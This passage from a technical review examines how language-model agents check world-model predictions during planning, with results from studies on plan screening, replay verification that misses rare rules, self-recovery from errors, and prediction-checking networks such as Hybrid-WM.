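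Checking a plan is less demanding when the agent can compare its predictions with observations during execution. After each action, the agent can replace the predicted state with the observed one, so its next prediction starts from the correct state, as far as the agent can observe it. Later steps of the original plan may still be wrong, but the agent doesn't have to execute the whole plan to find out.

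The 36% figure depends on the errors being independent, and often they are not. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a step-by-step world model feeds each predicted state into its next prediction. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of this feedback by planting a made-up fact in a model's internal state. The false fact persisted when the model fed its own predictions back in, but its influence faded in a version that reasoned through the intermediate steps without feedback. With the same underlying model, data and training method, the version without feedback was also more accurate over long horizons.

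This kind of dependence makes the rest of a rollout worse after the first error, but it doesn't change the chance of a first error. That chance does change when errors share a cause. If all of a world model's errors come from one false rule about PRESS, for example, plans that rely on the rule will tend to fail, while plans without a PRESS will be unaffected. An average error rate of 5% is then a poor estimate of the risk for either kind of plan.

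The planner can make matters worse because it looks for the plan that seems best in the world model, and a plan may seem best because the model is wrong about it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites earlier work that called this "hallucinating value". For example, under hypothesis D (RIGHT opens the door), the goal seems reachable in one action fewer than the shortest real route takes, so a planner that preferred short plans would choose the plan based on D.

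Prediction errors can also shrink during a rollout. *SmallWorlds* (2025) measured these errors in simulated physical environments. With one world model, MoSim, the error grew exponentially with rollout length, while with three others it grew much less. On a task with a spinning object the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. The corridor's end wall can also reduce the error. If the agent is in cell 4 with the door open but its model predicts cell 5, the actual and predicted positions are both cell 6 after two RIGHTs, because the wall blocks the second predicted move.

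*Imagine to Act* (2026) tests a model that generates the next screenshot of an app. The model's quality score fell from 70.71 after one step to 48.84 after ten. The researchers also ran an automatic quality filter over 9,504 generated screenshots from 1,599 imagined sequences. The share of individual steps that passed did not drop sharply at later steps. The filter removed sequences mainly because one bad screenshot was enough to reject the whole sequence, and longer sequences had more chances to contain a bad screenshot.

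### Screening the first few actions

A system can simulate only the beginning of a plan, since early steps are the easiest to predict. *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced PSALM, an early language-model system of this kind. PSALM starts with the names of the actions and the predicates that describe the environment, and has to learn each action's preconditions and effects. A language model proposes a sequence of actions, which PSALM executes. The language model and a rule-based parser then infer preconditions and effects from the result, and a classical planner uses them to look for a plan that should work. PSALM repeats this until a plan reaches the goal.

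Before executing a proposed sequence, PSALM checks the first ten actions against its current beliefs, a step called *prospection*. If an action's preconditions fail, PSALM replaces it and the rest of those ten with random actions that its beliefs allow.

A screen like this can prevent the system from correcting a false belief. If A is true but the system lists being in cell 2 as a precondition of PRESS, the screen will reject every PRESS from another cell, including the one that would expose the mistake. PSALM reduces this risk by attaching a probability to each belief. A precondition's probability starts at 1 when the language model first proposes it and is multiplied by 0.8 after each round in which the model doesn't propose it again. After three such rounds it is 0.51. PSALM draws a fresh set of preconditions each round according to these probabilities, so at that point the doubtful one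 is left out about half the time, and the screen lets the action through. Conditions that the parser has read from the environment's feedback keep a probability of 1.

In seven standard planning domains, PSALM's plans succeeded on every task, while the best language model planning directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 36.4%. PSALM also learned fully correct rules without screening, so screening does not explain this gap. But without screening, PSALM needed about 1.4 times as many actions on average, and more than twice as many in a bartending domain. In two domains with only a few possible actions, looking ten steps ahead slowed the search. Without error messages that named the failed precondition, PSALM learned only easy domains.

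*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to environments that the agent sees as images. Such messages are usually missing there, so a language model has to guess why an action failed. PSALM-V screens the first five actions and resamples any that break its current rules. In ALFRED, a simulated household, it succeeded on 74% of tasks, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet planning directly. The whole system contributed to that result, so the comparison below is a better guide to the value of screening. Rule accuracy is an F1 score for how well the learned preconditions and effects match the true ones.

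| Environment | Screening | Rule accuracy | Resets | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED (household) | Yes | 91 | 24 | 158 |
| ALFRED (household) | No | 76 | 29 | 151 |
| RTFM (grid game) | Yes | 100 | 10 | 135 |
| RTFM (grid game) | No | 100 | 59 | 306 |
| Overcooked-AI (two-agent kitchen) | Yes | 100 | 13 | 119 |
| Overcooked-AI (two-agent kitchen) | No | 100 | 72 | 463 |

In the two games, screening cut the number of actions needed for learning by more than half. In ALFRED it saved no actions, but the learned rules were more accurate. The comparison does not include how often the finished plans succeeded without screening.

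Zhu and colleagues added a check during execution to PSALM-V for a real robot arm that stacks coloured blocks. After each action, the system compares the before and after images with the action's description, and stops if they don't match. It learned all the rules in each of three tasks, after 9.3 actions on average. However, a mismatch can come from a faulty movement rather than a false rule. In one run, the arm put the blue block on the orange one by mistake, though the stacking rule was correct. PSALM-V still learned the right rules, but a system that rejected a rule after one counterexample might not have.

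### When a rule applies and when it does not

PSALM screens actions against beliefs that may have very little support. EvoBelief, by Wang and colleagues, lets only rules that meet explicit validation standards interfere with a plan. At each decision, the agent first proposes candidate actions without seeing the learned rules, and the language model predicts the result of each. Validated rules can then change those predictions, and the agent can veto an action that violates a precondition required by a rule. If a rule's condition does not hold, the rule makes no prediction and cannot veto anything by itself. When no validated rule applies, the agent makes the choice it would have made without any rules.

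The word "only" in hypothesis C means the rule predicts that a PRESS in cell 1 will leave the door closed. Without that word, the rule would be no reason to reject the PRESS.

EvoBelief's cooling rule in ALFWorld is also an "only if" rule. The agent first proposed cooling a mug from across the room, but the rule predicted no effect because the agent was not standing at the open fridge. The agent then went there before cooling the mug and completed the task in ten decisions, while the agent without learned rules used up its limit of 50.

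EvoBelief can also join rules into a short plan when the effect of one action meets the condition for the next. It checks each rule against the state predicted after the earlier steps, so a later rule doesn't have to apply when the plan starts. After executing the first step, it decides again using the new observation.

The fallback lets EvoBelief act in a new environment where it has no validated rules, but the agent then relies on the language model's guess with no learned rules to check it. A second source of predictions might help, such as the small network that Song and Cai train on observed transitions. They compare its predictions with the agent's imagined states.

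### One long plan or several short ones

An agent that sees only part of its environment has to decide how far to plan past what it has seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compares two approaches. A *conservative* agent uses only facts it was told or has observed. It plans as far as those facts allow, for example to the next unexplored room, and extends the plan after seeing the result. An *aggressive* agent fills in the missing facts with guesses, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

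The main test was Coin Collector, a text game with nine rooms. The agent knows which room contains the coin but not how the rooms connect. In some runs, the aggressive agents received hints, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. A hybrid agent started aggressively and switched to conservative planning after a set number of failures. The table shows averages over three models (Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) for runs in which the model wrote the plan itself. Each agent solved at least 99 of the 100 problems with every model.

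| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, no hints | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, no hints | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with hints | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Hybrid, with hints | 1.05 | 2.87 |

Without hints, guessing reduced model calls by about 13% and caused almost three failed attempts per problem. With hints, it reduced calls by about 42% but still caused 1.5 failures per problem. When the coin was five or six moves away instead of two, the aggressive agent without hints failed an average of 4.24 times, up from 1.93, and the conservative agent's calls rose from 3.14 to 6.62.

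The aggressive agents also made the mistake from the corridor example. Each planned move named a direction and the room the agent expected to reach, but the game used only the direction. In 809 of 3,953 planning rounds, a move succeeded but led to a different room than planned. The agent continued with the plan, and in all but four of those rounds the game rejected a later action in it. Comparing the expected room with the observed one would have caught the error immediately.

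Conservative planning did not help when the agent was wrong about its own position. In another version of the test, the model wrote a PDDL description of the game and a classical planner produced the plan. DeepSeek-Flash's conservative agent then averaged 1.59 failures per problem, 1.52 of them with a description that put the agent in the wrong room. This usually happened because the model had copied the starting room instead of updating it. A program could prevent this by filling in the current room from the latest observation.

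Agents also relied too heavily on the hints. When writing PDDL, the models tended to treat likely connections as facts, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes added back a connection it had already observed to be missing. Checking the plan's assumptions against the log would also catch that error. The hints came from the same 100 problems used in the test and were as accurate as such hints can be, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm wrong hints would do.

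In ALFWorld, where the agents could use common sense about where household objects belong, the results were similar when the model wrote its own plans. With Qwen3.8-27B, the aggressive agent failed 2.67 times per task and made 3.67 calls, while the conservative agent failed 0.14 times and made 5.89 calls. When the models wrote PDDL for this harder domain, both kinds of agent failed often, and the conservative one was no safer.

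Huang and colleagues recommend long plans when the agent has reliable prior knowledge and can easily undo a mistake, and short ones when failures have serious consequences or the environment is unfamiliar. In their games, a rejected action left the state unchanged, so a failure had little consequence, and they did not test the advice in real applications.

An agent can commit to a long plan and still check it if a program compares every result with the prediction, as Rodionov's executor does. This requires no model calls until a result differs from the prediction. The aggressive agents in this study had no such program, so some of the harm from their long plans may come from noticing errors late.

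### How often agents recover without help

An agent that makes no explicit comparison may still notice and correct an error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using desktop software and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help.

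In one run, an agent looking up a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the mistake at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. If the agent had predicted at step 3 that the departure field would be selected, comparing that prediction with the result could have exposed the error before it typed anything.

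Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the desktop recoveries took at most two steps and half of the web recoveries took at most three, but the longest took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. The desktop and web agents used different models and software, so the gap in recovery rates may not come from the web itself. Among the desktop agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Newer models may recover more often.

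The agent completed tasks more often only when it recovered from every error. Among runs with at least one error, it completed 60.0% of tasks if it recovered from all of them, 18.0% if it recovered from only some, and 20.6% if it recovered from none. These figures don't show that recovery caused the successes, since easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely.

Duan and colleagues conclude that a monitor should save outside help for errors the agent is unlikely to fix alone. Their predictor, ReCoF, uses up to five recent steps when an error occurs. Depending on the model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would not recover from. They did not test interventions, so it is unknown whether help at those moments would have led to more completed tasks.

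The case for waiting is weaker when the check only stops the current plan. The agent keeps control after a mismatch and can still recover on its own, but it starts recovering before taking more steps that depend on the error. Starting early matters most when one of those steps can't be undone, such as sending a message or placing an order.

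## How a hypothesis can pass every check and still mislead the plan

A replay check covers only the situations in the log, and a plan may lead to others. Suppose hypothesis A (PRESS opens the door from anywhere) is true in the corridor, and a program is correct except about what happens in cell 6. An agent that picks six actions at random reaches cell 6 only if it picks five RIGHTs and one PRESS, with the PRESS among its first three actions. That describes 3 of the 729 possible sequences, or 1 in 243. A log of 100 such episodes therefore has a 66% chance of never reaching cell 6, in which case the program passes the check even though every successful plan ends in that cell.

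### A tiebreak that random games rarely reach

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much such an error can hurt a planner's play. A language model receives a game's rules and records of some randomly played games, writes the game as a Python program, and revises the program until it passes a replay check. A planner then chooses each move by simulating several hundred continuations with the program. Its opponent uses the same planner with the true rules, so a correct program should score about 0.5, counting a draw as half a win.

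In small games with complete rules, Aguilar Martín found that every program that passed the check was also correct, or very nearly so, on the positions its planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, a complete search of 5,478 positions and 16,167 transitions found no error that could affect the planner. Random play covers such games well enough to reveal when a program is wrong.

A gap requires a rule that random play seldom triggers and good play often does. Such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, any rule that a planner could exploit also came up often by accident. The exception was army5x5a, a chess-like game on a 5 by 5 board in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Games between planners often ran to the limit of 100 moves, and random games seldom did. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that awards the game to the player with more pieces at the limit. The tiebreak decided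 2.5% of random games and, by one estimate, about half of the games between planners. (A separate measurement found only 28% of planners' games reaching the limit, so the second figure is uncertain.)

| Program | Author | Passed the check | Score against the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | Human | Always passes | 0.495 |
| Tiebreak missing | Human | Passes if the sample has no tiebreak | 0.404 |
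| Told all the rules | GPT-5.4-mini | 20 of 20 | 0.471 |
| Not told the tiebreak | GPT-5.4-mini | 9 of 20 | 0.345 |

In the main result, a planner scored 0.404 using a hand-built program that matches the true game except for a missing tiebreak, against 0.495 using the true game. Each figure is based on 2,400 games. Omitting the tiebreak therefore lowered the score by 0.091 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.117). The program was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner visited, but the few it got wrong decided games.

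The programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote lost more, probably because they contained other small errors. All nine programs that passed the check despite omitting the tiebreak were written from samples in which no tiebreak occurred. When a sample did contain one, the check rejected every program that omitted it.

If a program matches its environment everywhere, the planner loses nothing by using it. In the simulated software project that Schwoebel and colleagues used, planning with an exact program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true environment. A simple rule of thumb without a world model scored 5.0. Planning with a language model that predicted each next state scored 0, although some of that failure came from replies the software couldn't parse.

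### The chance that a sample misses a rule

Suppose a random game triggers the rule with probability r, which Aguilar Martín calls its *rarity*. One game misses the rule with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. If they do, a program without the rule passes the check and then loses the play cost in each game, on average. The expected harm is therefore

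harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

For a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 0.025, this gives:

| Random games in the check (N) | Chance of missing the rule | Expected harm per game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.055 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

The samples in these experiments held about 40 games each, so the formula predicts that about 7 of 20 samples would have no tiebreak. The actual number was 10, which is within the range of chance.

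The check needs roughly 3/r games to reduce the risk of missing a rule to 5%, where r is the fraction of games in which the rule applies. That is about 120 games for the tiebreak and about 1,200 for a rule ten times rarer. Random sampling therefore works well for moderately rare rules but needs many more games for very rare ones.

The formula assumes independent games with the same chance of triggering the rule. Replaying the same log after each revision does not increase N. An agent's own log also breaks the assumption, because the agent chooses each action based on what it has already seen. For example, the corridor agent trusted hypothesis C and only pressed in cell 2.

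The calculation also assumes that the harm a rule error does to play doesn't depend on how rarely the rule applies. To test this, Aguilar Martín varied the move limit from 30 to 100. The share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%, but the share of planners' games that did stayed between 18% and 28%, with no clear trend. In this game, a rule can become rarer in random play without becoming less important in good play. The harm could still change with a different planner or opponent.

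Even without that assumption, the play cost cannot exceed the probability that the planner queries the program about a situation the program gets wrong. Until such a query, a game played with the false program is identical to one played with the true rules. Queries about simulated moves count as well as those about real ones, so an error can mislead the planner about a situation that the game never reaches.

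The formula leaves out rules that appear in the sample but not in the language model's program. It also covers only one missing rule at a time.

### Planners that head for the error

A planner can favour a plan because its world model is wrong about that plan. Aguilar Martín (2026) built a simple example by hand in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*. A cart can collect a small reward on the left or approach a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way right. A world model program that omits the wall predicts that the cart will coast past that point. The planner using it drives the cart right and leaves it pinned against the wall in every episode, while a planner with the true rules goes left.

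In this case, the researcher could also prove that the check was informative about one region of situations, at least for errors of a certain smoothness. Only about 2% of the misled planner's queries fell in that region.

Neural world models can show a similar mismatch between accuracy and planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel on a two-room navigation task. It measured one-step prediction error on a scale where 1 means no better than predicting that nothing moves. With the larger budget of steps, the version with an error of 0.829 succeeded in 80% of trials, while the versions with errors of 0.410 and 0.116 succeeded in 14% and 26%. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so a comparison of only three can't show why the least accurate one planned best.

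One possible cause is training data with too little variety in the actions taken in each situation. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) found that a model trained on such data makes errors about the untried actions. A planner has to compare those actions with the tried ones, so the errors distort its choice.

### Why more examples did not repair the program

If the tiebreak never occurs in the sample, programs with and without the tiebreak rule make the same predictions for every recorded transition. No score based on those predictions can favour the correct program, however capable the language model is. The model would need to be given the rule or guess it from general knowledge.

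Aguilar Martín then gave the models transitions that did show the tiebreak. With 54 real examples and 12 rounds of revision, the programs still matched only 95.9% of the transitions and lacked the tiebreak rule. With 120 examples built from artificial positions, the larger GPT-5.4 model broke parts of the program that had been correct, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. When the prompt stated the rule, the model wrote it correctly on the first attempt, and the program scored 0.53.

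In a larger test, 120 programs written from 40, 120 or 200 initial games all lacked the tiebreak, even though most runs included more games during revision. The harness was partly at fault because it truncated its error messages and left out the expected values, so the models almost never received readable evidence of the rule. After Aguilar Martín fixed the messages, all 12 new programs still lacked the tiebreak, and nine of them reproduced nearly everything except the tiebreak transitions. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet identified the mismatches but followed the incomplete rules over the evidence, concluding that a draw at the limit "already matched the specification".

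That behaviour suggests the failures arose partly because the prompt presented the written rules as if they were complete. Agents playing ARC-AGI-3 receive no rules, yet some, such as Pan and colleagues', have inferred working models of all 25 public games from transitions. The army5x5a result therefore doesn't show a general inability to infer rules, and Aguilar Martín notes that stronger models might succeed.

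The follow-up's results with GPT-5.x models were more mixed. When the sample contained contacts with an omitted wall or a similar stop, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the omitted rule concerned a region of a plane, such as a disc that freezes anything entering it, they did not recover the region in any of 156 attempts. They could work out the disc's radius once told its form and location, so they had trouble finding the rule rather than fitting its numbers.

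### A wrong belief about what the agent cannot see

In a game with hidden information, a program has to predict moves, and it also needs a function that works out which hidden states are possible given what the player has observed.

Suppose the corridor agent can no longer see the door. Its program may correctly predict that RIGHT in cell 3 moves the agent if the door is open and does nothing if it is closed, but still wrongly infer that the door is open after the agent has bumped into it. A check that supplies the full state before each action, including the door, will miss this error because the program never has to infer the state.

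Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre cell from both players. GPT-5.4, which was not told which cell was hidden, wrote a program that predicted every full-state transition correctly but gave the right set of possible hidden states in only 18% of cases. A log of observations could expose such an error, because what a player sees next can depend on the hidden state.

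Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon by hand to show that a false belief can also decide who wins. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. Each player takes eight turns, and on every turn one of two moves is safe while the other loses at once. The safe move depends on the player's type and the turn number, so a single safe move reveals the type to an attentive opponent. In a final round, each player guesses the other's type, and the player with more correct guesses wins. If both guess correctly, the game is a draw.

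The hand-built faulty program infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round, then returns the opposite type. A check made specifically for such inferences compared 8,156 of them in 2,000 random games and found no mistake. It missed the error because two random players must make 16 safe choices in a row to reach the final round, which happens once in 65,536 games on average. The program then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with correct beliefs.

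The error lowers the score by exactly 0.5 per game because every draw becomes a loss, and 2,000 random games have a 97% chance of missing the final round. The same harm formula gives an expected harm of 0.485 per game, almost the maximum.

### Checking where the planner goes

The most direct remedy is to include games in the check that are played the way the planner plays. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between planners that used the true rules. The planners survived to the final round, and the check found 4 errors in 8,190 inferences, enough to reject the program.

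In army5x5a, testing programs on transitions from planners' games also revealed the missing tiebreak, but accuracy fell only to between 99.4% and 99.96%. An exact check rejects such a program, while someone looking at the average accuracy might think it excellent.

Passing checks on one kind of play is weak evidence that a program will pass on another. If a program is fixed before the check and then passes N independent games, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/N of similar games would expose an error. For 200 random games, that limit is about 1.5% of random games. The same errors might appear in most of the planner's games, so the program also needs to be checked on a sample of those.

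A check can also search for counterexamples without relying on a planner. Aguilar Martín explored the true version of Beacon, always extending the longest line of play first, and checked the faulty program's inferences against it at every position. The search found the error after 17 positions. Beacon makes this unusually easy because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves only one line to follow. In most games the number of lines grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding an error is only weak evidence that the program is correct.

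Both remedies depend on the true rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have. The agent can still collect transitions as it carries out its own plans and compare the results with its predictions. But it may discover a missing rule only after losing once because of it.

Aguilar Martín also examined a simpler safeguard, drawing a second random sample after the program is finished. If the program omits a rule because the first sample missed it, the error now goes undetected only if the second sample misses the rule too. The chance that both miss it is (1 − r)^(N₁ + N₂). With 40 games in each sample, the chance of missing the tiebreak falls from 36% to 13%. Drawing the second sample doesn't require knowing how to play well, but it too is likely to miss very rare rules.

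### Rules that were true yesterday

A rule can be true when it passes every check and become false later. In MiniGrid, the grid world where the green key replaces the blue one without notice after 20 episodes, the blue-key rule passes every check until the change.

After the environment's rules change, a replay check over the whole log would reject the correct new rule, because 20 episodes of old transitions contradict it. The agent has to stop counting the old evidence, as EvoBelief does. A sign of such a change is that a rule that has worked for a long time fails repeatedly under the same conditions.

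Wang and colleagues compared success before and after the change on three versions of the task. Each figure below is the percentage of 60 episodes that the agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5, completed. The second column shows the same agent without learned rules.

| Extra requirement | No learned rules, before / after | WorldEvolver, before / after | EvoBelief, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 95 |
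| The key only unlocks the door, and an empty-handed second try opens it | 2 / 0 | 7 / 17 | 78 / 82 |
| None | 48 / 50 | 20 / 27 | 83 / 78 |

EvoBelief recovered in all three versions, but the averages make the setback from the change look smaller than it was. The first 20 episodes include the time the agent took to learn the task, which lowers the "before" figures. In the task with no extra requirement, EvoBelief's advantage over the agent without learned rules disappeared in the first episodes after the change. In the run traced earlier, the agent succeeded again in the fourth episode after the change, before it had validated a green-key rule. If the keys changed every few episodes, the agent might spend most of its time relearning.

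The researchers had used the layouts for the two harder versions while developing the method. On new layouts for those versions, the success rate was 63% before the change and 76% after it. The agent without learned rules completed 1% of episodes overall. Renaming every colour and room did not hurt EvoBelief's performance, so it was not relying on what the names suggest.

Much of the recovery came from the experiments themselves, because testing a key may also open the door. An agent that ran experiments and learned rules but never used them in a plan still completed 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full method on the same layouts.

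### Long effort inside one theory

An agent can also keep gathering evidence and remain stuck if it always works within the same wrong theory. Rodionov reports a run like this on the ARC-AGI-3 game r11l. The agent had the replay verifier and used GPT-5.5 at the higher of the two reasoning settings in the main study, yet it solved only one of six levels. It scored 4.76%, which is the score for playing the first level as efficiently as a person and finishing no others.

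This design could handle the game. With the same verifier, the weaker GPT-5.4 scored 47.62% at the lower setting and 100% at the higher one, and GPT-5.5 scored 85.93% at the lower one. An agent that had no verifier and kept its theory only as text scored 90.56% with the same model and setting as the failed run. Rodionov describes the failure as tunnel vision in a single playthrough.

A replay check offers limited protection against this. It can force an agent to correct its description of what happened, but the agent may do so by adding an exception to its theory instead of questioning the theory. The agent can also be wrong about what the level requires even when its description fits every frame. The sign of trouble is a growing number of actions without progress. In another run, which Rodionov excluded from the results because a computer restart interrupted its batch, the agent took 1,008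 actions to finish the first level of the game sk48. The human baseline is 61, so the agent received less than half a percent of the level's score.

In response, Rodionov restored a prompt from his earlier agent. After a failed attempt, the controller checks whether the agent has taken more than 50 actions on the level since the last such prompt. If so, it sends the agent a message that it is probably missing something important, with instructions to review its earlier attempts, identify what it overlooked, form a new hypothesis and explain what it will do differently. The first-level prompt points to visual clues, and the prompt for later levels includes a question about what the world model lacks.

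With this prompt and a faster connection to the game, the agent solved all six levels of r11l and scored 82.49%. This was one run, and the design had already done well on r11l in other runs without the prompt, so the improvement may be luck. Between the same two sets of runs, the score on another game, wa30, fell from 92.70% to 43.73%. The controller also sends the prompt only after the game ends an attempt, so an agent that keeps playing without losing could keep following a wrong theory until it reaches the limit of 1,500 actions per level.

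## Whether checks reduce false predictions and invalid actions

Studies of checks need to measure false predictions, invalid actions and failed plans separately, because a check can reduce one without reducing another. For example, a check can stop an agent from walking into a closed door without making its predictions about the corridor more accurate. It can also correct those predictions without getting the agent to the goal.

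### Measuring one bad run

In the earlier run, the agent relies on hypothesis A (PRESS opens the door from anywhere) and never compares results with its predictions, but hypothesis C is true (PRESS opens the door only from cell 2).

| Action | Predicted | Observed | Wrong items | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESS | cell 1, open | cell 1, closed | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| RIGHT | cell 2, open | cell 2, closed | 1 of 2 | Yes |
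| RIGHT | cell 3, open | cell 3, closed | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| RIGHT | cell 4, open | cell 3, closed | 2 of 2 | No |

The hallucinated-state rate for this run is 5 of 8 predicted items, or 62.5%. The *invalid-action rate* is the share of attempted actions that the environment does not allow in its current state. The corridor allows a press anywhere, even a useless one, but not a step into a closed door, so the rate is 1 of 4, or 25%. (The progress-based definition from security planning would count the useless PRESS as hallucinated too.)

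In the first three steps, the agent is wrong about the door, but its action is allowed. *World Model Science* (2026) measures this combination separately, as a gap between the validity of an action and the accuracy of the agent's state. A study that counted only invalid actions would miss all three errors.

The hallucinated-state rate also depends on how the researchers count. If the agent reads the true state before each prediction, A mispredicts only the PRESS, and the rate drops to 1 of 8. If the state also included ten wall tiles that never change, the original five errors would be out of 48 items, or about 10%. Rates from different environments are therefore hard to compare.

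A third measure is the gap between predicted and real success, which is the share of plans that reach the goal in the world model minus the share that reach it in the environment. If 16 of 20 plans succeed in the world model and 9 succeed in the environment, the gap is 35 percentage points.

The fourth measure, *calibration*, is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. An agent that gives ten predictions 90% confidence each and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. To compute the *expected calibration error*, researchers group predictions by stated confidence and average the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighting each group by its size. An agent can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which tasks will fail, for example by answering "35%" every time when 35% of tasks succeed. AUROC measures that ability as the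 chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment can isolate the effect of a check only if the agents with and without it have the same language model, the same budget of model calls and actions, the same memory, and access to the same observations. Few studies hold all of these fixed. If only the checked agent could see the corridor's three-step log, it might reject D (RIGHT opens the door) just by reading step 1, and the experiment would then measure the value of the log.

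### A small model that checks the agent's predictions

In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai introduce Hybrid-WM, which gives a language agent a second source of predictions. They trained a neural network with fewer than 100,000 parameters on transitions from four kinds of planning problem: workflows, chains of tool calls, resource allocation and repairs. Each kind had 500 training tasks and 100 test tasks, 40 of which were of a different or harder type than the training tasks.

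At each step, the network predicts the next state for every available action, along with the action's validity, risk and long-term value. The agent sees the predictions for the actions with the highest predicted value and the highest predicted risk. It then chooses an action and makes its own prediction of the next state. Hybrid-WM scores how far the two predictions overlap:

overlap = items that both predict will change / items that either predicts will change

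The score is 1 if neither the agent nor the network predicts a change. In the corridor, an agent that believes D and goes RIGHT from cell 1 predicts that both its cell and the door will change. A network that has learned the real rules predicts only a change of cell, so the overlap is ½.

If the score is high, the agent can keep its action. If it is middling, Hybrid-WM raises the action's estimated risk. If it is low, Hybrid-WM sends the agent a message listing the disagreement, and the agent can correct its prediction, choose another action, or argue that the network is wrong. Hybrid-WM also asks the agent to pick a safer action if the estimated risk is too high. In one example, the agent predicts that finishing task 3 will also finish task 7, and Hybrid-WM replies that task 7 still depends on unfinished task 4.

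This check compares two predictions before the agent acts, so observed transitions affect it only through the network's training. The score also doesn't depend on what an item changes to, so the overlap is still 1 if the agent predicts that a task will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail.

| Planner | Success (%) | Hallucinated states (%) | Invalid actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
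| Agent that replans | 66.8 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| Agent with a verifier | 68.4 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Network alone, with tree search | 62.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Hybrid-WM without the correction gate | 77.2 | 10.8 | 8.7 |
| Hybrid-WM | 83.8 | 7.9 | 6.5 |

Hybrid-WM cut both error rates by more than half compared with replanning alone and raised success by 17 points. Over ten steps, the expected number of steps with an error fell from 3.1 to 1.3. Both error rates matter, as the second row shows: the verifier removed most invalid actions but had little effect on the hallucinated-state rate, and success barely changed.

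The fourth row comes closest to isolating the check. In that version, the agent receives the network's predictions without the correction gate, and it still shows most of the improvement. Adding the gate accounts for 2.9 points of the 12.6-point fall in the hallucinated-state rate and 2.2 points of the 10.4-point fall in invalid actions. It accounts for a larger share of the gain in success, 6.6 of 17 points. Most of the reduction in errors therefore seems to come from giving the agent better predictions. The replanning agent had no access to those predictions or to the transitions behind them. The network was also trained on reward and risk labels, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment would not have.

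### Simulated agents and live ones

To save money, Song and Cai replaced the language model in the experiments behind that table with a program that imitates an agent. The program samples the agent's choices, its false predictions and the results of its corrections. They set its error rates from five live episodes of GPT-4o-mini on the workflow problems, then applied a scaling factor to get rates for the other three kinds of problem. The environments followed their real rules.

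The simulation can compare designs under those assumptions, but it can't show how a real model responds to a correction, because the program samples the response. This limitation may affect a separate comparison of networks, in which the hybrid planner succeeded 77.7% of the time with a network that predicted 69.8% of transitions correctly and 76.9% of the time with one that predicted 99.5% correctly. Song and Cai conclude that the method doesn't need a strong network, but the simulated agent may also be insensitive to the quality of the advice. The weaker network was still 98.5% accurate about state changes, which the overlap score uses.

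In live runs with GPT-4o-mini across the four kinds of problem, the hallucinated-state rate fell from 17.6% without Hybrid-WM to 3.5% with it, which supports the claim about false predictions. Success was 100% in both cases, so we can't tell from these runs whether fewer false predictions lead to more completed tasks. The simulated agent scored only 66.8%, which suggests it was a poor stand-in for the live one. In another live test, where the agent navigated a large graph of facts, the hallucinated-state rate fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%, and success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%.

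Song and Cai also derive how much a correction step can help. If an agent's prediction is wrong with probability P, the check detects an error with probability α, and the agent then fixes it with probability β, the new error probability is

P′ = P(1 − αβ)

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.8, the check removes 48% of errors. The derivation assumes that the check never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. If it turns a fraction f of correct predictions into wrong ones, the formula gains a term, (1 − P)f. More accurate agents therefore need a more reliable check. With these values of α and β, an agent that is wrong 20% of the time benefits as long as f is below 12%, but for an agent that is wrong only 2% of the time, the check does more harm than good once f exceeds about 1%.

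### Rules learned from failed predictions

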